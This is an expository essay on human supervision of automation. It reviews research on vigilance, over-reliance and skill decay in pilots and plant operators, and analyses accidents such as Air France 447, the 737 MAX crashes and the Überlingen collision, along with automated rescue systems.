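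Vigilance experiments dating back to Norman Mackworth's work around 1950 found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Some plants made operators keep a log so that they would have to look at the instruments, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

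Bainbridge also saw a logical problem. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the person can't check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is odd to rely on it to approve them. She called this task impossible, which seems too strong for simple loops. A pilot who can't hold altitude as steadily as the autopilot can still read an altimeter and see that the aircraft is 300 feet low. The argument is stronger when the right answer is hard to recognise.

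A good controller can also hide a fault by correcting for it. If fuel drains unevenly and one wing grows heavy, the autopilot keeps the wings level by gradually applying more aileron. The pilot may learn of the problem only when the autopilot can no longer compensate. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor the variables they control for unusual movements.

Operators were not always willing to sit and watch. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. She thought a job with great responsibility, little to do and no chance to practise was one of the worst kinds. Her final irony was that the systems that rarely need a person may need the greatest investment in training, because the work provides so little practice.

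Her paper is mainly argument, supported by studies of process operators. Some of it now seems dated, since pilots no longer need to be convinced that simulators are valuable. But its basic predictions have held up well enough that Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) reviewed case studies from three fields in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* to see where the ironies persisted.

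### Vigilance, over-reliance and decay of skill

Supervising automation can reduce vigilance, encourage over-reliance and erode skill, and people often confuse these effects. Suppose that the altimeter feeding the autopilot sticks during a long cruise, and the aircraft slowly leaves its assigned altitude. Anna's vigilance has lapsed, and she doesn't notice because she hasn't looked at the standby altimeter for twenty minutes. Ben sees that the two altimeters disagree but over-relies on the automation, believing the one the autopilot uses because it has always been right. Carla spots the fault and disconnects the autopilot, but her skill has decayed because she hasn't flown without it for years, and she soon loses track of where she is on the route.

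Anna and Ben lack information, in the sense used for the four means of intervention, while Carla lacks skill. An alarm might rouse Anna but won't teach Carla to navigate, and practice in flying by hand would not make Anna look at the altimeter.

The effects are harder to separate in practice. Psychologists divide the errors of over-reliance into omissions, where someone fails to act because the automation raised no alert, and commissions, where someone follows its bad advice. To an observer, an omission looks just like a lapse of vigilance, because the person does nothing in both cases. It is also hard to say when reliance becomes excessive. Ben's instrument may have been right ten thousand times before. His mistake was skipping an easy check when he had a specific reason to make it.

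Pilots' own accounts suggest that their minds wander more when the automation is flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and asked them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time. This fell to 11.7 per cent when they moved the controls themselves but followed a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, and to 6.9 per cent when they flew on the basic instruments alone. Bainbridge would have expected this pattern, though a pilot whose mind wanders doesn't necessarily miss a warning, and an occasional stray thought during cruise may do no harm.

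Research on cars is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on. Some found that partial automation pushed mental workload to an unsuitable level, while others found that workload was about the same as in manual driving.

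### Does more automation make failures worse?

Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reaches decisions by applying stored knowledge, and then made the system fail. They measured situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. The amount of awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept before the failure.

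Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive thinking. People have to consider the alternatives when they work out a route themselves, but they can accept one shown on a screen without doing so. If Endsley and Kiris are right, better displays would not solve the whole problem, because people may have had no reason to use the information in front of them.

Wickens named the wider pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that more automation should improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but do more damage when it fails. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments.

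The experiments compared different degrees of automation. Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at any of these stages, or if it takes on a later stage. For example, a cockpit display that tells the pilot to shut down a failing engine has a higher degree of automation than one that only identifies the failing engine, because it chooses an action as well as analysing information.

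To combine the results, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by how well people did. It then used Kendall's tau to measure how far the two rankings agreed. Take every pair of conditions in an experiment. Let C be the number of pairs in which more automation went with a better result, and D the number in which it went with a worse one. If there are no ties,

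τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A tau of +1 means that every increase in automation helped, and −1 means that every increase hurt. Differences that were not statistically significant counted as ties. Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation. After a failure, people do significantly worse with high automation than with low or medium, and low and medium tie. More automation then helped in none of the comparisons (C = 0) and hurt in two (D = 2), so tau, corrected for the tie, is −0.82.

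| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

For workload, a negative tau means that people felt less burdened. The table fits the lumberjack effect, but the evidence that performance declines when automation fails is weaker than the evidence for automation's benefits. Only five of the nine experiments on failure found a decline. The average of −0.34 reached p = 0.03 in a one-tailed test, which tests only for harm. A two-tailed test, which allows for an effect in either direction, would give about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Tau also shows the direction of an effect but not its size, so we can't tell from −0.34 whether a failure delayed people by half a second or half a minute.

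The most useful finding for designers concerned the step from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that spanned this step, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after failure. The meta-analysis therefore recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a failed takeover would be serious. That advice is sensible, but the −0.90 is weak evidence because, going by the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six appear to have tested people after a failure.

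Better displays might reduce the trade-off. Slides on a NASA website recommend transparency, which means making the automation's workings visible, to support situation awareness. The meta-analysis found no benefit from clearer displays, but it included too few experiments to rule one out.

Although nearly all the participants were students, the experiments can still help identify a cause. Researchers can give people the same task and the same failure in a laboratory and change only the automation, so a consistent difference in the results probably comes from the automation. But an afternoon's experiment cannot show decay of skill, because students who learned the task that morning have no long-practised skill to lose. Their problems after a failure must have had more to do with attention and awareness.

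Laboratory experiments also make failures unrealistically common. Many present several in one session. People often miss the first and then do better with later ones because they have learned to expect them. An airline pilot may go years without a serious autopilot failure. In this respect, experiments with students could make supervision look safer than it is.

### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

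Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning came to doubt the lumberjack effect after years working with realistic control-room simulators. Their 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, lists studies going back to 1997 and has a subtitle about the "road to disillusionment".

*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning's critique of the meta-analysis, noted that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise and found that routine performance got worse with more automation. Another, the only one of the four with a result for performance after a failure, tested air traffic controllers and found no effect on anything it measured. The experiments therefore provided almost no evidence on whether experts suffer from the lumberjack effect.

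Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that automation increases along a single scale in real workplaces. They cited a working group on flight-deck automation, which found that several airlines had taught their pilots a fixed series of automation levels and later dropped it. Pilots can use the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle in various combinations, which don't fall into a single order. At a meeting on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience found the idea of levels useful, and nobody said yes.

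Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room. The procedures were manual or had different degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction. They found no effect on workload or on how crews performed when something failed.

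Wickens and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal, objecting mainly that the automation had never failed. The fault was a plant valve that did not close, and the computer system that guided crews through the procedures kept working. One would expect a working system to help crews deal with a broken valve. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the system itself breaks or gives bad advice.

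Wickens and colleagues also disputed the measure of situation awareness. Crews had rated which plant readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They also thought the paper on the experiment gave too little weight to the crews' own reports of more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased. Each condition had eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a real difference. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the gains from automation with the losses.

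Wickens and colleagues are right that this experiment did not test failed automation, and they call it an open question whether their theory holds for experts. The experiment is still relevant to a situation designers care about, in which the equipment breaks but the automation keeps working. The results show no sign that automation makes crews worse at handling equipment failures of this kind, but with so few crews, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

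Full-scope simulators are the best place to settle how supervising automation affects attention and skill, because the crews are real and researchers can simulate whatever failures they choose. But the simulators are expensive and qualified crews are scarce, so experiments tend to be small. The nuclear industry has reason to want an answer because, according to *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025), economics is pushing designers of advanced reactors to consider higher levels of automation.

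### What airline pilots forget

To measure how skills decay without practice, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer in 1971 trained pilots until they were proficient at flying on instruments, stopped their flying altogether, and tested them again four months later. Casner and colleagues recount that the hand-eye skills of reading the instruments and moving the controls held up surprisingly well if the pilots had learned them thoroughly. But the pilots had become significantly worse at thinking skills such as remembering the steps of a procedure, picturing where the aircraft is and recognising that something is abnormal.

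Modern airline pilots don't stop flying, but they spend most of their time supervising. Casner and colleagues studied whether this has a similar effect. Their 16 volunteers all flew the Boeing 747-400 for US carriers and averaged 17,844 flight hours. Each was to fly with a co-pilot who would carry out routine requests but offer no advice.

The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, with few large errors in any condition during the approach to landing. The worst results came in the missed approach, when the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. When pilots steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots. They missed 2 of 32 with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Casner and colleagues suggest that the fast pace of a missed approach was more likely to overwhelm the pilots' scanning and control skills.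 Pilots missed more speeds in the half-automated cockpit than in the more manual one, which supports Jamieson and Skraaning's complaint about treating automation as a ladder.

The pilots did much less well at navigation, which they had to do by radio beacons without the flight management computer or its map. All had trained for this early in their careers, but none had practised it recently. They could still tune the beacons, but many lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven of the 16 missed by a wide margin the point where they should have started the missed approach, six did not fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors.

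The researchers also made some instruments fail after secretly turning off the failure warnings. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said aloud that something was wrong. Yet five did not check the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. The pilots were vigilant enough to notice the problem, but many lacked the habit of following up a suspicion.

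In the last failure, a blocked air-pressure system made every airspeed reading wrong, a type of fault that also preceded the crash of Air France 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots slowed enough to set off the stick shaker, which rattles the controls to warn of a stall. Fourteen responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots resolved the problem after at most two warnings, while the others had between four and 13.

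Pilots whose minds wandered more also did worse. The correlation between stray thoughts and navigation errors was 0.56, so one accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in the other. The correlation between stray thoughts and stall warnings was 0.76. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop following the flight when the automation is on gradually lose the skills they would practise by following it. That is plausible, but with only 16 pilots tested on a single day, the explanation may instead be that some pilots are less attentive in general. No one tested these pilots before they spent years with automation, so how much skill they had lost is inferred from what they said about their training.

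### Long-haul and short-haul pilots

German researchers found clearer signs that hand-flying suffers too. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared two groups of pilots at a European airline, expecting them to differ widely. The 27 long-haul captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the past month, and the 30 short-haul first officers had made 16.6. The airline rostered nearly all of them for the experiment, so the sample wasn't limited to pilots confident enough to volunteer.

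In the early hours, after a simulated flight towards Munich, a scripted fault disabled the autopilot. The pilots had to follow the radio beams to the runway by hand, with no flight director. Seven captains and two first officers strayed beyond the limit for a licence test. On average, the captains deviated from the beams more than twice as far as the first officers did.

The groups differed in more than practice. The captains were about 20 years older, flew a much heavier aircraft and had left flight school long before. Their latest simulator sessions had concentrated on command decisions, while the first officers had been doing manual flying. Choosing two extreme groups makes it easy to find an effect but hard to tell whether practice caused it.

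A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016), separated some of these factors by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four equal groups: captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet type predicted flying accuracy best, and the long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than time since flight school or total experience. This makes age and rank poor explanations, although long-haul pilots also differ from short-haul pilots in ways other than practice, such as flying different aircraft and crossing more time zones.

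These results seem to conflict with those of Casner and colleagues, who thought hand-flying was well preserved. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each team defined an error. Casner's team counted an error only when a 747 pilot was 300 feet or 10 knots off, or let the course needle reach the edge of its scale. The German researchers recorded much smaller deviations from the ideal path. Pilots could lose some precision and still fly safely by hand, and Bainbridge expected such a loss in gain and timing.

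Pilots may not be aware that they have lost skill. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they had retained a high degree of skill, but their performance on all five manoeuvres fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. Surveys are therefore a poor guide to how well pilots fly, though they can establish how often pilots practise or how confident they feel.

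### Does regular manual practice restore skill?

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. If that idea was laughable, she wrote, they needed simulator practice instead. Many airlines follow a version of her first suggestion by letting pilots turn off the automation on suitable flights. Simulator sessions are also routine, so in principle pilots get both kinds of practice.

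Pilots often practise the wrong part of manual flying. Of the 16 pilots Casner and colleagues surveyed, 11 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two ever turned off the flight director as well. With the flight director on, pilots steer by hand towards a mark on a display and don't have to work out for themselves where to go. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to keep pilots good at scanning the instruments.

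There is fairly good evidence that pilots who have flown by hand recently fly better. Besides the two German studies, Haslbeck and colleagues describe earlier work by Ebbatson, in which manual flying in the few weeks before a test mattered more than total career hours. But these studies compare pilots who happened to have practiced different amounts. None of them gave extra practice to a randomly chosen half of a group of pilots whose skills had slipped, then retested the whole group some months later. Until somebody does, the idea that practice restores a lost skill remains a reasonable assumption, and nobody can say how much practice would be enough.

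Among the 16 Boeing 747 pilots, however, recent hand-flying practice had no significant association with performance during the arrival or approach. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instruments were no better at handling the three failures. With so few pilots, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, which would fit the earlier finding that pilots cope better with emergencies they are expecting.

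Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots practise the thinking skills more often, and note that an inexpensive computer-based simulator may be adequate. Bainbridge had likewise thought that a primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that only fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. Pilots could also work along with the automation, for instance by estimating when to descend before looking at the computer's answer. This would cost almost nothing and give practice on every flight. But Casner and colleagues are unsure that people can get much better at monitoring a system that seldom fails.

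Haslbeck and Hörmann suggest that long-haul pilots train specifically in manual flying, or also fly short routes, where they would land more often. That might preserve a skill pilots already have. All 16 Boeing 747 pilots studied by Casner and colleagues said they had practised hand-flying on basic instruments a great deal in their early training, and Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring results may not hold if future pilots get less of this practice.

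## What do aircraft accidents and automated rescues show?

Accident investigators study real emergencies, which they cannot repeat as researchers can in a simulator. Flight recorders often show to the second what the automation did and how the pilots responded, so we can ask whether each crew had the authority, time, information and skill to step in.

### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in charge. The French air accident investigation agency, the BEA, concluded in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, and the automatic throttle disconnected soon after. The flight-control computers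 also switched to a mode without their usual protection against a stall.

The crew needed to do very little. In the investigators' simulation, an aircraft left alone would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. The pilot flying instead moved the stick almost from stop to stop and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed and lost speed. A stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

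The pilots had authority throughout. The control surfaces followed their commands, and the engines responded normally. The pilots had little time, since the aircraft left its flight envelope in under a minute, but the original fault was brief. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for 29 seconds, and all three speed displays agreed again about a minute after the disconnection.

The crew's information was much worse. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but the crew's screens showed no clear message about it. The cockpit had no display of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, which determines whether the wing stalls. The flight director's guidance bars vanished and came back several times, and for ten seconds they were set for a climb of 6,000 feet per minute. The BEA thought the bars may have led the crew to believe they were doing the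 right thing.

The stall warning was also confusing. The aircraft's computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. Their training material had linked the shaking that precedes a stall with flying too fast as well as too slowly, but on this aircraft it occurs only near a stall. The investigators also cited experiments in which people under a heavy workload trusted their eyes and disregarded a sound that conflicted with what they saw.

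The crash is weak evidence that pilots lose skill to automation. Both copilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous year, but neither had practised the procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude. They may have lacked a skill they had never had the chance to learn.

The BEA's broadest criticism was of the assumptions behind the aircraft's approval. Engineers had classed a total loss of airspeed readings as a "major" failure, a mid-level severity category, because they expected a crew to keep the aircraft steady, diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. The safety case counted steady flying and diagnosis as separate defences, but the pilots' confusion caused both to fail, since they could not diagnose the fault while the aircraft was climbing and rolling.

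### The 737 MAX

A similar assumption lay behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which a faulty automatic function kept acting against the pilots. The new model's larger engines, in redesigned housings, tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

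The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one, so a false high reading from that sensor was enough to activate it. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators identified this dependence on a single sensor. The pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS moved it again if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches.

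With a working sensor the loop would correct itself, because lowering the nose lowers the angle of attack. With a sensor reading 20 degrees too high, the measurement could stay above the threshold even when the nose was already too low. Let *a* be the movement in each activation and *r* the fraction of it that the pilot undoes. After *n* activations the stabiliser is out of position by

d = na(1 − r)

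If a pilot undid 90 per cent of each movement, the remainder would add up to two full activations after 20 activations. As it built up, the pilot would have to pull harder and harder on the control column to hold the aircraft level.

Lion Air 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US safety board, describes the flight from recorder data. As the aircraft lifted off, the left control column began to shake, falsely warning of a stall, and the left airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the right. After the crew retracted the flaps, the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. They trimmed it back, and about five seconds later it moved again. They extended the flaps, and the movements stopped for almost two minutes. After the flaps were retracted again, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down more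 than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they only partly reversed. All 189 people on board died.

Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than its right. The crew discussed the cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor and apparently used them, which was the approved remedy. The switches also disconnect the pilots' own electric trim, and the aircraft was still badly out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The recorder shows two short electric trim commands from the pilots half a minute before impact, so the motor must have been reconnected. MCAS acted five seconds after those commands, and the aircraft pitched down.

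The Ethiopian crew therefore had limited authority. They could switch off the faulty loop, but doing so also took away their easiest way to undo what it had already done.

### What Boeing assumed about the pilots

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would act without cause and classed the hazard as "major", the same classification given to the A330's airspeed failure. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the column and, if the movement continued, would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure. US regulatory guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions.

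An "immediate" response is a poor assumption in a time budget because it leaves no time to notice or diagnose the fault. The accident pilots were not especially slow to act. The Ethiopian captain began to trim against the first stabiliser movement three seconds after it ended, or about 12 seconds after it started. But neither crew treated that movement as a runaway stabiliser. Boeing expected them to recognise a *continuous* movement, whereas MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts and paused whenever a pilot trimmed, so a pilot could easily think that trimming had fixed the fault.

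Boeing's simulator tests could not have revealed the difficulty because they did not simulate the sensor failure that triggered MCAS. Its engineers moved the stabiliser at the speed and for the duration of an MCAS command, and watched how pilots reacted. The test pilots had to interpret a moving trim wheel and a heavy control column, but not the column shaking and the airspeed and altitude alerts that the accident crews also faced.

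The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately allowed for the effect of several alerts at once. It asked the FAA to make Boeing, and then the makers of other airliners, reassess any system whose safety depended on an immediate and correct response from pilots, considering everything the crew might see and hear. It also asked for tested methods for checking such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first. A joint FAA and industry study had already warned in 2002 that methods for predicting human error in a design were unsatisfactory.

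This criticism seems right whether or not the pilots responded correctly. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the board had not analysed their actions. A safety case that relies on the pilot must hold for the range of pilots who will fly the aircraft, when all the alarms are sounding.

The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty reading. After several unwanted movements, the captain used the cutout switches to disconnect the motor, reconnected it, saw the problem return almost at once, and disconnected it again. He had, in effect, identified the fault by experiment. The crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. So a crew could recover, as Boeing had assumed, but not promptly or reliably.

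After landing, that crew reported several faults but did not mention the shaking column or their use of the cutout switches. The sensor, a replacement fitted just before the flight, had an error of about 21 degrees and stayed on the aircraft. The next crew took off with the same fault, not knowing that the previous crew had used the switches to deal with it.

### Two orders over Überlingen

In both earlier cases a machine failed, but over southern Germany on 1 July 2002, a collision-avoidance system gave good advice and a crew followed a person instead. A Tupolev 154 bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. Each carried TCAS, a device that detects other aircraft by radio and coordinates with the other aircraft's TCAS so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

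The Swiss air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. David Learmount, writing for FlightGlobal, reports that its crew obeyed within seven seconds. TCAS then issued an advisory to climb. One crew member pointed out the "climb" advisory, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction seven seconds after the advisory, and they kept descending.

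The 757's crew had received a TCAS command to descend at 21:34:56. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigators, the pilots switched off the autopilot and began to descend about two seconds later. At 21:35:10 they received a TCAS command to descend faster. They reported the manoeuvre to the controller at 21:35:19, and 13 seconds later the two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

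By then the 757 had descended about 1,100 feet. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the 757 would probably have passed several hundred feet below it, even without the faster descent. The gap would have been wider still if both crews had followed TCAS. The danger arose because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller.

The Tupolev's pilots had authority over their aircraft and 36 seconds between the first advisory and the collision, and descending needs no special skill. They had two clear instructions but no dependable rule for choosing between them. The BFU found that the international and national rules on TCAS, and the instructions from its manufacturer and the airlines, were incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* also reports ambiguity in the international procedures. The controller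 was alone because his employer had for years let one of the two controllers on duty rest during quiet nights. He did not know which advisory TCAS had given the Tupolev's crew.

Two control loops were acting to separate the same pair of aircraft, and neither received the other's output. Either could have succeeded alone. International rules have since made clear that pilots should follow the TCAS advisory even when a controller tells them otherwise. That change took some discretion away from people and almost certainly made flying safer.

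| Crew | Authority | Time | Information | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Full | 46 seconds to the continuous stall warning | Conflicting displays, no clear message about airspeed | No high-altitude practice in hand-flying |
| Lion Air 610 | Trim worked, but MCAS kept reversing it | Several minutes, under constant interruption | False stall warning, nothing to identify MCAS | Corrected the trim more than 20 times, did not use the cutout |
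| Ethiopian 302 | Cutout also removed electric trim | Short, with heavy control forces | False stall warning and several alerts | Knew of the cutout, could not restore trim |
| Tupolev over Überlingen | Full | 36 seconds from advisory to collision | Two opposite orders | Sufficient |

All four rows involve poor information. This partly reflects the choice of cases, since a simple mechanical jam would have produced a different table. But the pattern suggests that guaranteed authority, the means that is easiest to grant through laws and manuals, protects people less than it seems to, because an override switch is of little use to someone who can't tell which system to override.

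### When the automation makes the save

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or focused too long on a target. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, so automatic ground-collision avoidance, which the US Air Force began using on its F-16s in 2014, acts by itself.

The system compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery at that moment. It does nothing while this path clears the ground by a sufficient margin. When the margin is about to disappear, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard, then hands control back once the aircraft is clear. The pilot can override it at any point.

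A rough calculation shows how the system can wait without being late. An aircraft at speed V, pulling n times the force of gravity, follows a curve with a radius of about V²/(g(n − 1)). If it starts in a dive at angle γ, it loses a height of

h ≈ V²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1))

before it levels out. At 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, a pull of 5 g costs about 213 metres and a gentler pull of 3 g about 427 metres. The aircraft is sinking at 125 metres per second, so a pilot who intends to pull 3 g must start 1.7 seconds earlier than a system that will pull 5 g. By the time the system acts, an alert pilot would normally have acted already.

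That interval makes the system acceptable to pilots. If it stepped in sooner, it would interrupt deliberate low flying, and they would be tempted to switch it off. It takes over only in the last moments, when an unconscious pilot has none of the four means and a conscious one has almost no time to act. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Counting a save means judging that the pilot would not have pulled up unaided, but there is little doubt when the recording shows an unconscious pilot in a steep dive.

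Garmin's Autoland, a civil system fitted to some light aircraft, goes further and completes the flight. It chooses an airport, makes radio announcements, lands and stops. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can also start itself when it detects that the pilot may be incapacitated. It was reportedly first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when a twin-engined King Air landed near Denver after losing cabin pressure. According to the operator, the two pilots were conscious, had put on oxygen masks, and chose to leave the system in control.

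If that account is right, it is a good example of control by supervision, because the pilots could have taken the aircraft back and judged it better not to. They might well have landed safely themselves, so this single case shows that the system works outside tests, but not that it saved anyone.

### Two software faults, two speeds of correction

In October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Mexico to New Jersey suddenly pitched down without a command from the crew. Several people were injured, and the aircraft diverted to Florida. The autopilot stayed engaged, and the aircraft lost height only briefly. A flight-control computer apparently caused the upset and the rest of the automation helped to contain it, so the event can't be classed simply as an automation failure or an automated rescue.

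About a month later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the aircraft's flight-control computers. Regulators ordered operators to correct the fault before further passenger flights. The recall covered thousands of aircraft, most of which only needed to revert to an earlier software version.

After the Lion Air crash the FAA also acted quickly, but it relied on the pilots and left the software unchanged. Its emergency directive of 7 November 2018 described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told crews to set the cutout switches and leave them there. Four months later the Ethiopian crew apparently set the switches but still could not save the aircraft.

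The two cases are not fully comparable, because reverting to proven software is easier than redesigning a function, and investigators had only begun their work in 2018. Still, the FAA's directive relied on pilots to correct a fault within seconds, while engineers had months to remove it.

### Accident rates across generations of aircraft

Manufacturers commonly sort jet airliners into four generations. The first had simple autopilots and dials. The second had better automatic flight systems, and the third added electronic displays and the flight management computer. In the fourth, computers interpret the pilot's commands and normally keep the aircraft within its flight envelope. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen with each generation, and the fourth generation's advantage is greatest for crashes that follow a loss of control in flight.

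This is the strongest evidence that delegation has made flying safer. The improvement is in loss-of-control accidents, which envelope protection should prevent. Air France 447 fits this pattern, because its crew stalled the aircraft only after that protection was lost.

But as automation increased, engines also became more reliable, weather forecasts and radar improved, and airlines adopted better training in how crews work together. Newer aircraft also tend to fly for richer airlines between better-equipped airports. Comparing generations therefore attributes some of the effects of these other factors to the aircraft. The MAX is also hard to classify by generation, because it is a new model of an old design, with a new automatic function and an old arrangement of controls.

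Some of the most valuable devices, including TCAS and ground-proximity warnings, tell pilots what to do but leave the flying to them. The falling accident rate is therefore evidence for automation that informs the crew as well as automation that acts in its place. It doesn't show how much each kind has contributed, or whether pilots could still take over.

### The interventions nobody writes up

Investigators write long reports about crashes. A pilot who disconnects a misbehaving autopilot and lands on time may write a few lines, or nothing. When an autopilot prevents a pilot's mistake, there is usually no report, because nobody knows a mistake was coming. The public record therefore includes failed interventions by people and machines but omits most of the successful ones.

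Accident reports alone can make automation look dangerous even when it makes flying safer. Suppose that ten million flights without automation would produce 100 fatal accidents, and that automation prevents 90 of these but causes five new ones. Fatal accidents fall by 85 per cent, from 100 to 15, but someone who reads only the accident reports will see that the share involving automation has risen from none to a third. The more of the old accidents automation prevents, the larger its share of those that remain.

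Publicity can also make automation look better than it is. Dramatic rescues make the news, and manufacturers have a strong incentive to promote them, while an unnecessary activation that only annoys the pilot is likely to be recorded only in a maintenance log.

The BEA, which investigated the Air France 447 crash, also analysed 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise on the A330 and the related A340, none of which ended in a crash. The autopilot disconnected in every case, and every aircraft stayed within its flight envelope. In one case the airspeed was continuously invalid for three minutes and 20 seconds, much longer than on Air France 447.

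The recorded data and the crews' accounts contained no evidence that any of the 13 crews had carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four had not identified the problem. Most held the usual cruising attitude or descended a little. They survived without the diagnosis on which the safety case depended, so their survival does not vindicate the assumption that pilots will cope. Understanding the problem was therefore less essential than the Air France crash alone would suggest, provided the pilot left the aircraft roughly as it was.

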